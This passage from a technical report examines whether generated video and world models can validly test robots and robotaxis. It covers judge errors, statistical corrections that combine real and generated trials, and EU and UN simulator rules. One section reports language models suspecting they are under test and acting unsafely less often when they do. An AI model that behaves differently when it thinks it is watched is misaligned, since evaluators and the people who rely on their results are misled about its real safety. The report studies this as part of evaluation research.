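Robots that move among pedestrians raise the same problem. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) tests a simulated robot in 2,155 episodes taken from videos people filmed while walking. The robot starts where the person filming stood and must reach a point at least 15 metres along their route. Recorded pedestrians can't step aside for it, so the study also uses pedestrians controlled by two models, one rule-based and one learned from data. Even the route the person actually walked counts as a collision in 28% of episodes, which suggests that the simulator puts people or obstacles slightly in the wrong place. Some of the robot's collisions may be false for the same reason.

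*NavIsaacLab* (2026) builds its crowds with physics and computer graphics. *NavThinker* (2026) uses a world model to predict what the robot's depth camera would see after each action, but tests it among simulated pedestrians. Accurate predictions in that setting show that the model has learned how a program moves pedestrians. *PEDRA* (2025) evaluates how realistically pedestrians move in generated video, but its crowds don't include a robot. None of the three robot studies compares generated video with the way people reacted to a real robot.

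A tester could also compare real and generated reactions to a robot that talks. The robot could make the same request to a hundred people, and the tester could compare the shares who comply, refuse or ask a question with the shares in a hundred generated videos. Each person could take part only once, because a second request would no longer surprise them.

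## Could the result come from flaws in the video or in the judge?

Even if the generated truck driver brakes exactly as the real one would have, the test can still give the wrong result. The taxi's software receives only generated images of the truck, and if these blur the truck or show it at the wrong distance, the taxi may hit a truck that it would have detected on the road. The person or model that judges from the video whether the vehicles touched can also be wrong.

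### The same planner on real and generated footage

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Waymo, tested whether a planner, the part of the software that chooses a path, plans differently from generated video than from real video. The video generator recreated real driving scenes from the map, the positions of all road users, the time of day and the weather. The planner made ten plans from each real video and ten from its generated copy. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets, then shuffled the 20 plans into two random groups 1,000 times. The generator failed on a scene if fewer than 5% of the random splits were further apart than the original sets.

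The generated video passed in 69.6% of scenes, whereas perfect video would pass in about 95%. The average distance between the planned path and the car's actual path, measured over five seconds, rose by 14%. The videos were only 128 by 128 pixels, so a generator that produces sharper video might do better.

The test is also lenient. When the researchers withheld the positions of the other road users, so that the generator put cars in the wrong places, 55.3% of scenes still passed. This may be partly because the planner also received the car's recent positions and speeds as text, and a planner that hardly uses the images will make the same plans from bad ones. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found that a planner can rely on such inputs instead of the camera. The car's acceleration shows whether the human driver has started to brake, and their planner slowed down in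 response to that number rather than the scene. Fréchet video distance, the measure Nvidia used for OmniDreams, did not detect the misplaced cars. It was 39.9 with the correct positions and 39.0 without them, where lower is better.

Flawed images can hide failures as well as cause them. Generated rain raised the planner's error by only 2% compared with generated dry weather. On real recordings, its error was 13% higher in rain than across all drives. Harder traffic on rainy drives may explain the larger increase, but generated rain may also degrade the images less than real rain does, for instance because it leaves out drops on the lens.

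### Finding a truck and following it

Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLens*, ran perception software trained on real footage on videos from six driving world models. The table compares the best model on each task with the benchmark's reference score, presumably the score on real footage:

| Task | Reference | Best generated video | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the road | 40.6% | 35.6% | 87% |
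| Detecting objects in 3D | 44.7% | 33.2% | 74% |
| Predicting which space is occupied | 37.1% | 26.8% | 72% |
| Tracking objects over time | 36.3% | 15.3% | 42% |

A different generator did somewhat better on detection. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that a detector kept 82% of its performance on a fully generated set of videos, with no bad clips removed. Tracking degrades most because the same truck has to stay recognisable from frame to frame. This is a serious weakness in the merge, where the taxi has to follow the truck over time to estimate its speed.

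Liang and colleagues also rebuilt three-dimensional scenes from the videos and compared the depths with those from real footage. The average error was between 7% and 12%, or roughly 1.5 to 2.5 metres for a truck 20 metres away. Images from neighbouring cameras often didn't match where their views overlapped. On a score for this match, the best generator reached 68% of the reference and the worst 33%. Human ratings did not reveal these problems. The model whose videos people found most realistic had the lowest tracking score.

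### How a small flaw grows

In a closed loop, the policy acts on a flawed image and the generator then continues from the result. *WoVR* (2026) identifies this feedback as one cause of false successes in robot tests. Suppose each new stretch of video has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that changes what the policy does. If the policy plans every 0.53 seconds, as in OmniDreams, about 7% of four-second runs and 31% of 20-second runs will contain such a flaw. The real figures could be higher, because one flaw makes the next more likely.

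Zhu and colleagues, who also used OmniDreams, limited their runs to four seconds to keep the frames undistorted. In robot videos compared in *ProWorld* (2026), some world models had lost objects or misplaced grasps after about 20 seconds. The driving planner in WorldLens scored 71 to 79% for open-loop plan quality, but in closed loop it completed at most 13.5% of its route on average with any of the generators. Liang and colleagues blame the generated worlds, but they give no closed-loop result for the same planner with flawless images, so some of the failures may be the planner's own.

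A test has to imitate the robot's other sensors as well as its cameras. PiL-World, by Ma and colleagues, gives the policy the commanded joint positions as if the robot had reached them. If an object blocked a real arm, the joint sensors would report a different position, which the policy could use to detect the problem.

A tester can separate some of these errors with real footage. The tester runs the policy on the original recording, then on the same recording after the simulator's resizing, compression and decoding, and finally on a generated version. If the policy's behaviour already changes on the processed recording, the image processing caused the change. If it changes only on the generated version, the generated content caused it.

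### Reading contact from pixels

Judges have trouble even with real video. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models that read images and text could tell if a robot had succeeded at its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts, most of them real. Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts really fit together, no model exceeded 60%.

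The judges did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. Contact is harder to judge, because the evidence that a gripper has closed on something may be only a few dozen pixels. In one recording, grapes seemed from one camera to be between the gripper's fingers, but two other cameras showed them on the table, and the model Gemma 4 judged the attempt a success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's output described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, mostly from Gemma, but in those cases it tended to judge unclear outcomes as successes.

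Other judges err in the opposite direction. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that its judge recognised 90% of 50 failed real attempts but only 66% of 50 successful ones. At those rates, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would appear to succeed in about 63% of runs.

Judges can also miss a brief event because they don't see the whole video. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 received 12 frames from each 101-frame clip. Those 12 frames are enough to show where an object ends up, but a touch lasting five frames can fall between two of the sampled frames.

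The same judge's verdicts matched the outcome measured by a physics simulator on 81.6% of the simulator's videos, but on only 64.5% and 66.4% of videos from two world models. The lower figures combine errors in the video with errors in the judging. If the judge is as accurate on generated clips as on the simulator's, and its mistakes are independent of the video's, the world models showed the right outcome about 73% and 76% of the time. If generated clips are harder to judge, the true rates are higher.

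### Five false alarms in six

Collisions are rare, so even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs truly end in a collision, and that the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not there is one:

| | Judge reports a collision | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs with a collision | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 runs without one | 495 | 9,405 |

The judge flags 590 runs, or 5.9%, and 495 of these flags, about five in six, are false. A developer who counted every flag as a collision would overestimate the collision rate almost sixfold. False flags also make differences between systems look smaller. A second system that collides twice as often would have 680 flagged runs, only 15% more than the first.

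Alt (2026) found the same problem on a small scale in *SayDo*, a robot safety benchmark. A language model judged written answers about what a robot should do, and Alt checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 48 (96%). But the judge had called only three of the 50 answers unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those three. A developer therefore has to check a judge separately on runs with and without collisions, because a judge can be accurate overall even when most of its flags are wrong.

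An uneven mix of successes and failures can also make a useless judge look accurate. RoboFAC-7B, a model built to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set in FailBench, it labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

### Better judging

If judges made errors independently, the developer could remove most of the false alarms by counting a collision only when two judges agreed. With two judges from the example, about 90 true flags and 25 false ones would remain, and the developer would miss about 10 collisions instead of 5. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, because they look at the same unclear pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three best models, the score rose only from 76% to 78%, whereas independent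 errors should have raised it to roughly 83%. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised Gemini's score by about as much, from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Human judges also need checking. In *Inertial Video World Models*, a person scored each of the 720 generated runs only once, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed. Judges who know which policy is new may also be more lenient with it, which blind judging prevents. In *WALL-SS* (2026), blinded annotators scored 600 pairs of real and generated robot runs, and the outcomes matched in 527. However, hiding which policy is being tested is easier than hiding whether a clip is real or generated, because judges can often see that a clip is generated.

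A judge also needs a rule for videos that break down. *WALL-SS* counts them as failures if the run can't recover, and the scoring guide in *RoboWorld* (2026) gives the lowest score to some of the world model's own errors. These rules can distort comparisons between policies. Suppose two policies each fail in 5% of real runs, but the video breaks down in 5% of runs with policy A and 15% with policy B, perhaps because B moves the arm faster. If the breakdowns count as failures and occur independently of the real ones, A appears to fail in about 10% of runs and B in about 19%.

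It would be better to report the unclear runs separately. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of cases in which the judge reached a verdict and the error rate among those verdicts. Without that share, a judge that declined every hard case would look very accurate.

The surest way to avoid errors of judgement is to measure the outcome. When Alt's models controlled a simulated robot arm, a program read the results from the simulator's record of every object. Four of the sources in FailBench recorded forces or sound, which could show contact that the camera missed, but the 13 judges did not receive these data. A purely generated video has no forces or positions to measure. If a separate simulator such as AlpaSim tracks the road users, a program can check whether their bounding boxes overlap, but the tester must also check that the video shows the vehicles where the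 simulator places them. For all other generated video, measurements can only help testers check the judge beforehand, on real or simulated runs with known outcomes.

### Can the system tell that the footage is fake?

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in use. Most of the evidence for this comes from text-based tests of language models, but Alt's study includes models that see camera images. He gave six of them harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a request to mix two liquids that turn out to be bleach and acid. Where he could read a model's reasoning, it included a suspicion that the scenario was a test in 19% of the cases that called for a single answer and 6% of the cases where the model controlled a robot step by step.

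DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, because some hazards may be both easier to recognise and more typical of a test. In one run, it wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation but still poured the bleach into the acid. Alt's images came from a graphics engine, so these rates may not apply to generated video.

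Alt found in early versions that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so he put one or two harmless tasks before it. A tester using generated video could do the same.

A driving policy can behave differently in generated footage without having any concept of a test. If its developer trained it in the same generator, it may have learned to exploit the generator's quirks. Zhu and colleagues' results show no sign of this. A planner trained in OmniDreams succeeded in 93.0% of test runs there, while one trained on real recorded images succeeded in 95.2%. This is weak evidence because there were only 90 test events. A developer can reduce the risk by using different generators for training and testing.

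## Can a few real tests correct the errors of many generated ones?

A developer who runs some scenes both in reality and in generated video can measure how far the video's failure rate is off, then use that difference to correct the failure rate from a much larger set of videos. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for combining a small set of experimental data with many machine predictions. Control variates, an older technique for making simulations more precise, work in nearly the same way.

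Suppose a robot goes through 100 scenes both in reality and in generated video. It fails in 12 of the real scenes and 4 of the generated ones, and those 4 are among the 12. The video test misses 8 failures, so its failure rate is 8 percentage points too low. In 2,000 further scenes, run only in video, the robot fails in 4%. Adding the 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

The 100 real trials had already given 12%, so what the developer gains is precision. The standard error from the real trials alone is

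√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 3.2 points.

The corrected estimate has two sources of error, the share of failures that the video misses (8 in 100) and the failure rate in the 2,000 videos. Together they give

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) = 2.7 points.

Reaching 2.7 points without generated runs would take about 140 real trials, so the 2,000 generated runs are equivalent to about 40 extra real trials.

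In general, let Y be 1 if the robot fails in reality and 0 otherwise, and let V be the same for the video. With n scenes run both ways and N more run only in video, the estimate and its variance are

p̂ = (1/N) Σ V_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − V_i)

Var(p̂) = Var(V)/N + Var(Y − V)/n.

Generating more video reduces only Var(V)/N, which is already tiny in the example. Even with unlimited generated runs, the 100 real trials would give an estimate only about as precise as 144 real trials alone.

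### When the correction is right on average

The estimate is unbiased however bad the video is, because the video's average cancels out:

E[V] + E[Y − V] = E[Y].

The correction works only if V has the same average in both sets of scenes. The developer therefore has to draw both sets at random from the same population, and use the same policy, world model and judge for both. That population also has to match the robot's working conditions. Errors in scoring the real trials remain in the estimate, since nothing corrects Y.

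A developer can easily break these conditions by accident. Suppose half the scenes are easy and half are hard, and the video misses failures in 2% of the easy scenes and 14% of the hard ones. If the developer stages only easy scenes because they take less time to set up, the correction will be 2 percentage points instead of 8. The estimate will then be 6%, half the true rate of 12%, and the standard error will not reflect this bias.

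### Failing in the same scenes

Suppose a different world model also shows 12 failures in the 100 scenes, but none in the 12 scenes where the real failures occurred. Its failure rate is exactly right, but the standard error of the corrected estimate rises to about 5 points, so the developer would have done better to ignore the video. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) states that combining the two sources helps only if Y − V varies less than Y. A world model can rank policies and even measure their failure rates correctly without meeting this condition.

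Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a weight, which can be close to zero if the simulator is uninformative. With the best weight, the variance is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)) · Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same scene. Estimating the weight from the same trials adds a very small bias, which the developer can avoid by using separate data. The gain grows slowly at first and then steeply:

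| Correlation | Worth of 100 real trials with 2,000 generated runs | With unlimited generated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 188 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 438 | 526 |

The correlation in the robot example is 0.55. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning, in which a correlation of ρ reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction of about ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. The paper's formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 real trials.

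Few studies of world models report the correlation within scenes, but some publish enough data to calculate it. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the actions from 105 real robot runs in its own model, SkeLAM. The success rates of seven policies in the videos differed from their real success rates by only 4.8 percentage points on average, but the videos were much less accurate for individual runs. The reported percentages imply that 9 of the 105 real runs succeeded, and that the videos showed success in 3 of those 9 and in 7 of the 96 failures. The correlation is therefore about 0.25, so adding generated videos to 100 real trials would give at most the precision of 107 real trials alone. For Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5, the correlation was about zero.

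DreamTrue showed the wrong ending in 23 of 240 runs, and its results imply a correlation of 0.80. With that correlation, 100 real trials combined with generated ones could be as informative as up to 280 real trials alone. But the study compared DreamTrue with a physics simulator instead of a real robot. Both studies also replayed recorded actions, and agreement could be lower if the policy had to react to generated images.

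### Real trials saved so far

Badithela and colleagues tested the correction on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using a physics simulator for the generated tests. They made a 3D model of each item from a single photograph and scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Luo and colleagues tested Sim2Val on a four-legged robot and on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes for the driving tests.

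| Test | Runs or items compared both ways | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, policy trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Same policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at junctions, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in walking speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

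The correlation can be fragile. For the general policy, it vanished when Badithela and colleagues left out one starting position that was hard both in reality and in the simulator, so most of the correlation had probably come from that position.

At a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of nearly half, twice what Badithela and colleagues achieved. They used a fixed weight of 1 and confidence intervals that remain valid for any number of trials, which are wider than the usual approximate ones. This caution seems justified, because when they compared two versions of a simulator, the intervals from control variates could become less reliable as they added simulated runs. Their own guarantee still depends on random sampling, but most of their extra simulated objects came from a separate library because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

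The driving result is impressive because 138 real scenes, combined with the simulator, gave as precise an estimate as 807 would have without it. But the simulator reconstructed the same drives with the same driving policy, so its results were likely to correlate very highly with the real ones. The reconstruction is less reliable when a what-if test moves the car away from the recorded drive. The study also measured an average distance, which is much easier to estimate than a collision rate.

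For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But training the network used up 50 of the 200 paired runs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for pairs. It trains a network on other data, such as simulations or tests of earlier policies, to predict the outcome of a scene. The developer applies the network to many untested scenes from the place where the system will operate, then corrects the predictions with a few real results from there. In one test, using results from the United States to help estimate a driving policy's planning error in Germany reduced the estimate's variance by 15 to 20%. In another, using results from five earlier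 policies to help evaluate a sixth reduced the variance by 38%, equivalent to running about 60% more trials, but this test used a closed-loop simulator in place of real driving.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue that all such corrections waste most of the simulator's output, because extra simulations stop improving the estimate when real data is scarce. They instead use simulations to decide how much weight to give each real trial, as a gambler bets more when the odds look better. They prove that this beats a plain average only if the reduction in variance outweighs the squared bias that unequal weights can introduce. An inaccurate simulator can therefore still help, but the developer gives up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average.

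A developer can also run fewer real trials by measuring more in each one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a method that scores progress instead of just success or failure and needs about 45% fewer trials to compare policies. That is a larger reduction than Badithela and colleagues got from simulation. A comparable safety score might be the smallest distance between a gripper and a person's hand.

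Badithela and colleagues, *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* all ran their tests without a video generator. Badithela and colleagues name action-driven video models as a next step, so it is still unknown how much real-robot testing these models would save.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If the real failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 real trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

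Generated runs don't remove this limit. Suppose neither the real robot nor the generated one fails in the 100 paired scenes, and the generated robot fails in 1% of 2,000 further videos. The measured correction is zero, so the estimate stays at 1%, with an apparent standard error of 0.2 points. But the videos could miss failures in up to 3% of scenes without any of those failures appearing in the 100 pairs, so the real failure rate could be about 4%. The standard error is too small because the formula estimates the variation in missed failures from a sample that contains none.

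The correction also works only for the kinds of scene that the developer has included in real trials. If fog is common on the road but rare in those trials, the developer can give each foggy trial more weight, though this increases the standard error. If there were no foggy trials, there is nothing to reweight. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) makes the same distinction for the actions in a world model's training data, where statistical corrections can compensate for actions that are rare but not for actions that are absent.

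Missing scenes are a particular problem in safety testing, because the most dangerous scenes are the hardest to stage. A company can film a gripper closing near a dummy hand, but it can't arrange for inattentive truck drivers to pull out in front of a robotaxi. The correction also can't show what would have happened if the taxi had gone first in the recorded merge, because there is no real run in which it did.

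### Confidence estimates from world models

Where real trials are missing, it would help to know which parts of a generated video to distrust. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add a small network to a robot world model for this purpose. The network uses the model's activations and the robot's actions to estimate the probability that each small element of the compressed video is within a chosen distance of its true value. A decoder turns these probabilities into a heat map with low-confidence areas in red.

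One way they train the network is with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the probability the network gives that an element is accurate, and y is 1 if the element was accurate and 0 if not. If elements of some kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when q is 0.7, so training favors probabilities that match how often the elements are accurate.

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the elements given 70% confidence are accurate. Mei and colleagues tested calibration on held-out recordings from Bridge, a collection of robot-arm tasks in 24 environments, and on a second collection, DROID. They measured the average and largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, and report good calibration. Lower confidence also correlated with larger errors in the video.

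A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can hide large errors in the parts of the picture that matter. If 95% of the picture is a motionless table with perfectly calibrated confidence, and the model is overconfident by 40 points about the other 5%, the average gap is at most 2 points. That 5% may include the few dozen pixels that show whether the gripper is holding the cup. A tester would need to check calibration separately for the outcome of the task.

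Mei and colleagues ran a real WidowX 250 arm under conditions and with actions unlike those in training. They report that confidence remained calibrated even where the video became much worse, and that it could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. This is encouraging, but the test provides little evidence about a new robot, because Bridge was recorded with the same type of arm, or about traffic, where much of the uncertainty concerns what other people will do.

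Another way to estimate uncertainty is to generate several futures from the same start and see how much they differ. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real events fall within that range. The researchers gave 11 video models up to two seconds of recorded driving from each of 200 scenes and generated 16 futures per scene. A program then measured both the generated and the real video for quantities such as the distance to the car in front.

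If the 16 generated futures had the right probabilities, the real outcome would be equally likely to have any of the 17 ranks when all the values are sorted. It would fall below or above all 16 generated values in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It actually fell outside their range in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and in 61% for the worst. In one scene, the car in front braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 futures.

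Some of the models' futures were too similar to each other, while others erred consistently in one direction. Epona and DrivingWorld tended to put the car in front too far away, which could make a following car look safer than it is. The largest errors were in the motion of the car carrying the camera, which the models had to predict. In a closed-loop test the policy would supply that motion, so the errors might be smaller. Still, agreement among 16 generated futures is weak evidence that the real future will be similar.

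Discarding the runs in which a model has low confidence can make a robot look safer than it is. If the robot fails in 12% of all scenes, but in 40% of the tenth that the tester discards, the remaining runs will show a failure rate of about 9%. It is better to keep the low-confidence scenes, run a larger share of them in reality, and weight the results to compensate for the uneven selection.

Even this can go wrong when failures are rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues showed this in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), using 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their methods checked payments more often when a model was unsure about them. The model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the methods seldom checked those. With 2.5% of payments checked, intervals that should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time did so in only 63 to 82% of repetitions.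 When the researchers chose payments at random and used the model only for the correction, the figure was 92%.

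## What would a developer have to show before a regulator could rely on generated video?

A regulator who receives the results of a million generated drives first has to decide whether to trust the simulator that produced them. Engineers who use simulation to design rockets and heart valves faced this problem long before video generators existed. Two well-known standards for dealing with it are NASA-STD-7009, which covers models used in NASA's projects, and ASME V&V 40, which covers models of medical devices. Both combine verification, validation and an estimate of uncertainty, and require more evidence when more depends on the result.

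### Checking a simulated brake test

Suppose a simulator has to predict how far a taxi travels after it brakes hard at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). With a friction coefficient μ of 0.7 and gravity g of 9.81 m/s², the basic equation gives

d = v² / (2μg) = 16.4 metres.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Suppose it moves the car forward in steps of a tenth of a second, using the car's speed at the start of each step. It will overshoot by about 0.75 metres. Halving the step halves the error, so an engineer can keep shortening the step and check that the answer approaches 16.4 metres.

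Validation means comparing the prediction with an experiment. If a real taxi needs 19 metres to stop on a test track and the program predicted less, the program may be solving the equation correctly, but the equation leaves something out, such as the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

Even a validated simulator needs inputs that nobody knows exactly. If the friction could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the stopping distance could be between 14.3 and 19.1 metres. If a simulated taxi stops two metres short of a truck at a friction of 0.7, that doesn't establish that a real one would avoid a collision, because at 0.6 it would travel 2.7 metres further. The developer has to allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin.

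Under ASME V&V 40, how thorough these checks must be depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. An engineer who uses the 16.4 metres to plan a track test needs few checks, because the track test will expose a mistake. The same number needs many more checks if it is the only evidence that the taxi can stop for a child.

### The European rules

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Part 4 of its Annex III requires a manufacturer that uses a simulator to explain what it is for, justify how far its results may differ from real ones, and list the scenarios used to validate it. The manufacturer can compare simulated and real results on, for example, how often the sensors detect an object, how positions and speeds change over time, and when the car begins to brake. It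 may validate the models of the camera, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, or test the whole system together.

The manufacturer then has to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins to match. The assessment ends by defining an "envelope" within which the simulator may support the approval. As in ASME V&V 40, the degree of scrutiny depends on the possible harm to people and on how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.

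The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, and be able to trace each result to its version. If a model has random outputs, the manufacturer must measure how much they vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The 2022 text of Part 4 never mentions generative or learned models. But it applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so a manufacturer may submit generated video if it can meet the same requirements.

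### The UN rules

The United Nations has drawn up two sets of rules for automated driving on the same technical foundation. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, they differ in legal force:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may adopt, change or leave |
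| Likely users | EU, Japan, South Korea | Also the United States, China and Canada |
| Status in early December 2026 | Awaiting the end of an objection period | Established on 24 June 2026 |

The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to the member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and take effect at once, unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027. Opposition on that scale seems unlikely because the parallel Global Technical Regulation passed by consensus, with only Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

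The requirements for simulators grew out of UN guidelines on testing automated driving. In July 2024, a working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed turning those guidelines into binding provisions. London summarises the resulting draft in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers must document the scope, limits, assumptions and uncertainties of their simulators, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism, but the quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk. London, who works for rFpro, a seller of physics-based simulators, adds his own advice to use the most "physically grounded" simulation available for important decisions.

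The draft also lets authorities go beyond the documents and demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But it sets no score that a simulator has to reach. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese representative explains that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. This makes it easier to submit evidence from a new kind of simulator, but each authority has to decide how accurate the simulator must be. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing of vehicles in general, participants had not yet agreed on safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

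Sidley, London and Inside Global Tech all discuss the UN rules without mentioning generative simulators. Regulators have paid more attention to learned models as drivers than as test tools. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of the rules for "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs lists three concerns about these systems: nobody can see how they produce their outputs, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to trace. All three apply equally to a video generator used to test such a system.

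The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but Sidley notes that this doesn't change American law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US road safety agency NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on advanced testing methods. For now, no federal rule on automated driving requires an American robotaxi company to prove to a regulator that its video generator is accurate.

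### A simulator with no equation for braking

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual methods assume a trusted simulator and an untrusted driving system. When the simulator is a world model, both are untrusted, so a crash in the video may be the fault of either. The paper proposes an "admissibility ladder" of five levels, L0 to L4, that a world model has to climb before its closed-loop results count as evidence of safety. A good Fréchet video distance would not be enough under this ladder, which regulators have not adopted.

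Verification is the hardest of the usual requirements to apply, because a video generator contains no equation for the taxi's stopping distance that an engineer could solve independently. The developer can still check the code around the network, such as whether braking commands arrive with the right sign and units. The developer can also generate the video with more noise-removal steps and see whether the result settles, much as an engineer shortens the time step in a physics simulator. This would be worthwhile for a model like OmniDreams, which uses only two steps. But a settled result only shows that the program reproduces what the network has learned. If the network has learned that snow doesn't affect braking, the stopping distance will still be wrong however many steps the developer adds.

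Under the EU rules, verification is meant to provide assurance about inputs that nobody can test. A well-established equation, solved correctly, gives some such assurance, but a trained network gives very little, so the developer of a video generator needs far more validation.

The EU rules also require a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer varies the inputs to find out which ones matter most. Paired tests can serve as this analysis for a video generator. They have already shown that many generators barely respond to changes in friction, so a developer would have to exclude icy roads from the envelope or show that its model responds better.

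#### Training data

Part 4 requires manufacturers to document the data they use to validate a simulator and how they fit its parameters to data. Fitting a physics simulator may mean adjusting a few dozen numbers, such as tyre stiffness, to match track tests, while training a video generator adjusts billions of numbers to match millions of clips. If a developer starts from another company's model and doesn't know which videos it was trained on, a regulator cannot tell which situations the training covered. But the rules allow products from outside suppliers, provided the manufacturer explains why it trusts them.

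Validation is also weaker without records of the generator's training data. If that data included a dashcam video of a famous crash, the generator may reproduce the crash from memorized footage but fail on a similar one.

#### Random outputs

Exact repetition is the easiest requirement to meet. The developer stores the seed, the network's weights, the software and the hardware configuration. The hardware matters because some processors add numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences, and in a closed loop these can grow into a different course of events.

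Measuring the variation takes more work, because the developer has to generate many clips of each scene. A regulator should also insist that the developer choose the seeds before the test. Otherwise, the developer could run many seeds and submit only the clips in which its taxi did well.

#### New versions

An engineer can improve the rain in a physics simulator without changing how vehicles brake, but retraining a video generator can change every weight in the network. A version with better rain may therefore also show trucks braking differently. The EU rules let manufacturers carry over documents from earlier assessments, but this would be hard to justify for a retrained generator without repeating the validation.

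If a developer tests several versions of a video generator on the same events and picks the one with the highest score, that score will tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the developer tests 20 equally accurate versions, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. To avoid this, the developer needs a set of events that it uses only once, to test the final version.

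#### The edge of the envelope

The EU rules require manufacturers to list the scenarios in which they validated the simulator and the limits of each parameter, with enough scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside those limits. Track tests at 40 and 60 km/h are a good reason to trust the braking equation's prediction for 70 km/h, because the same physics applies. This reasoning fails for a learned model. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with rolling balls, the model's error was about 35 times as large outside its training range as inside.

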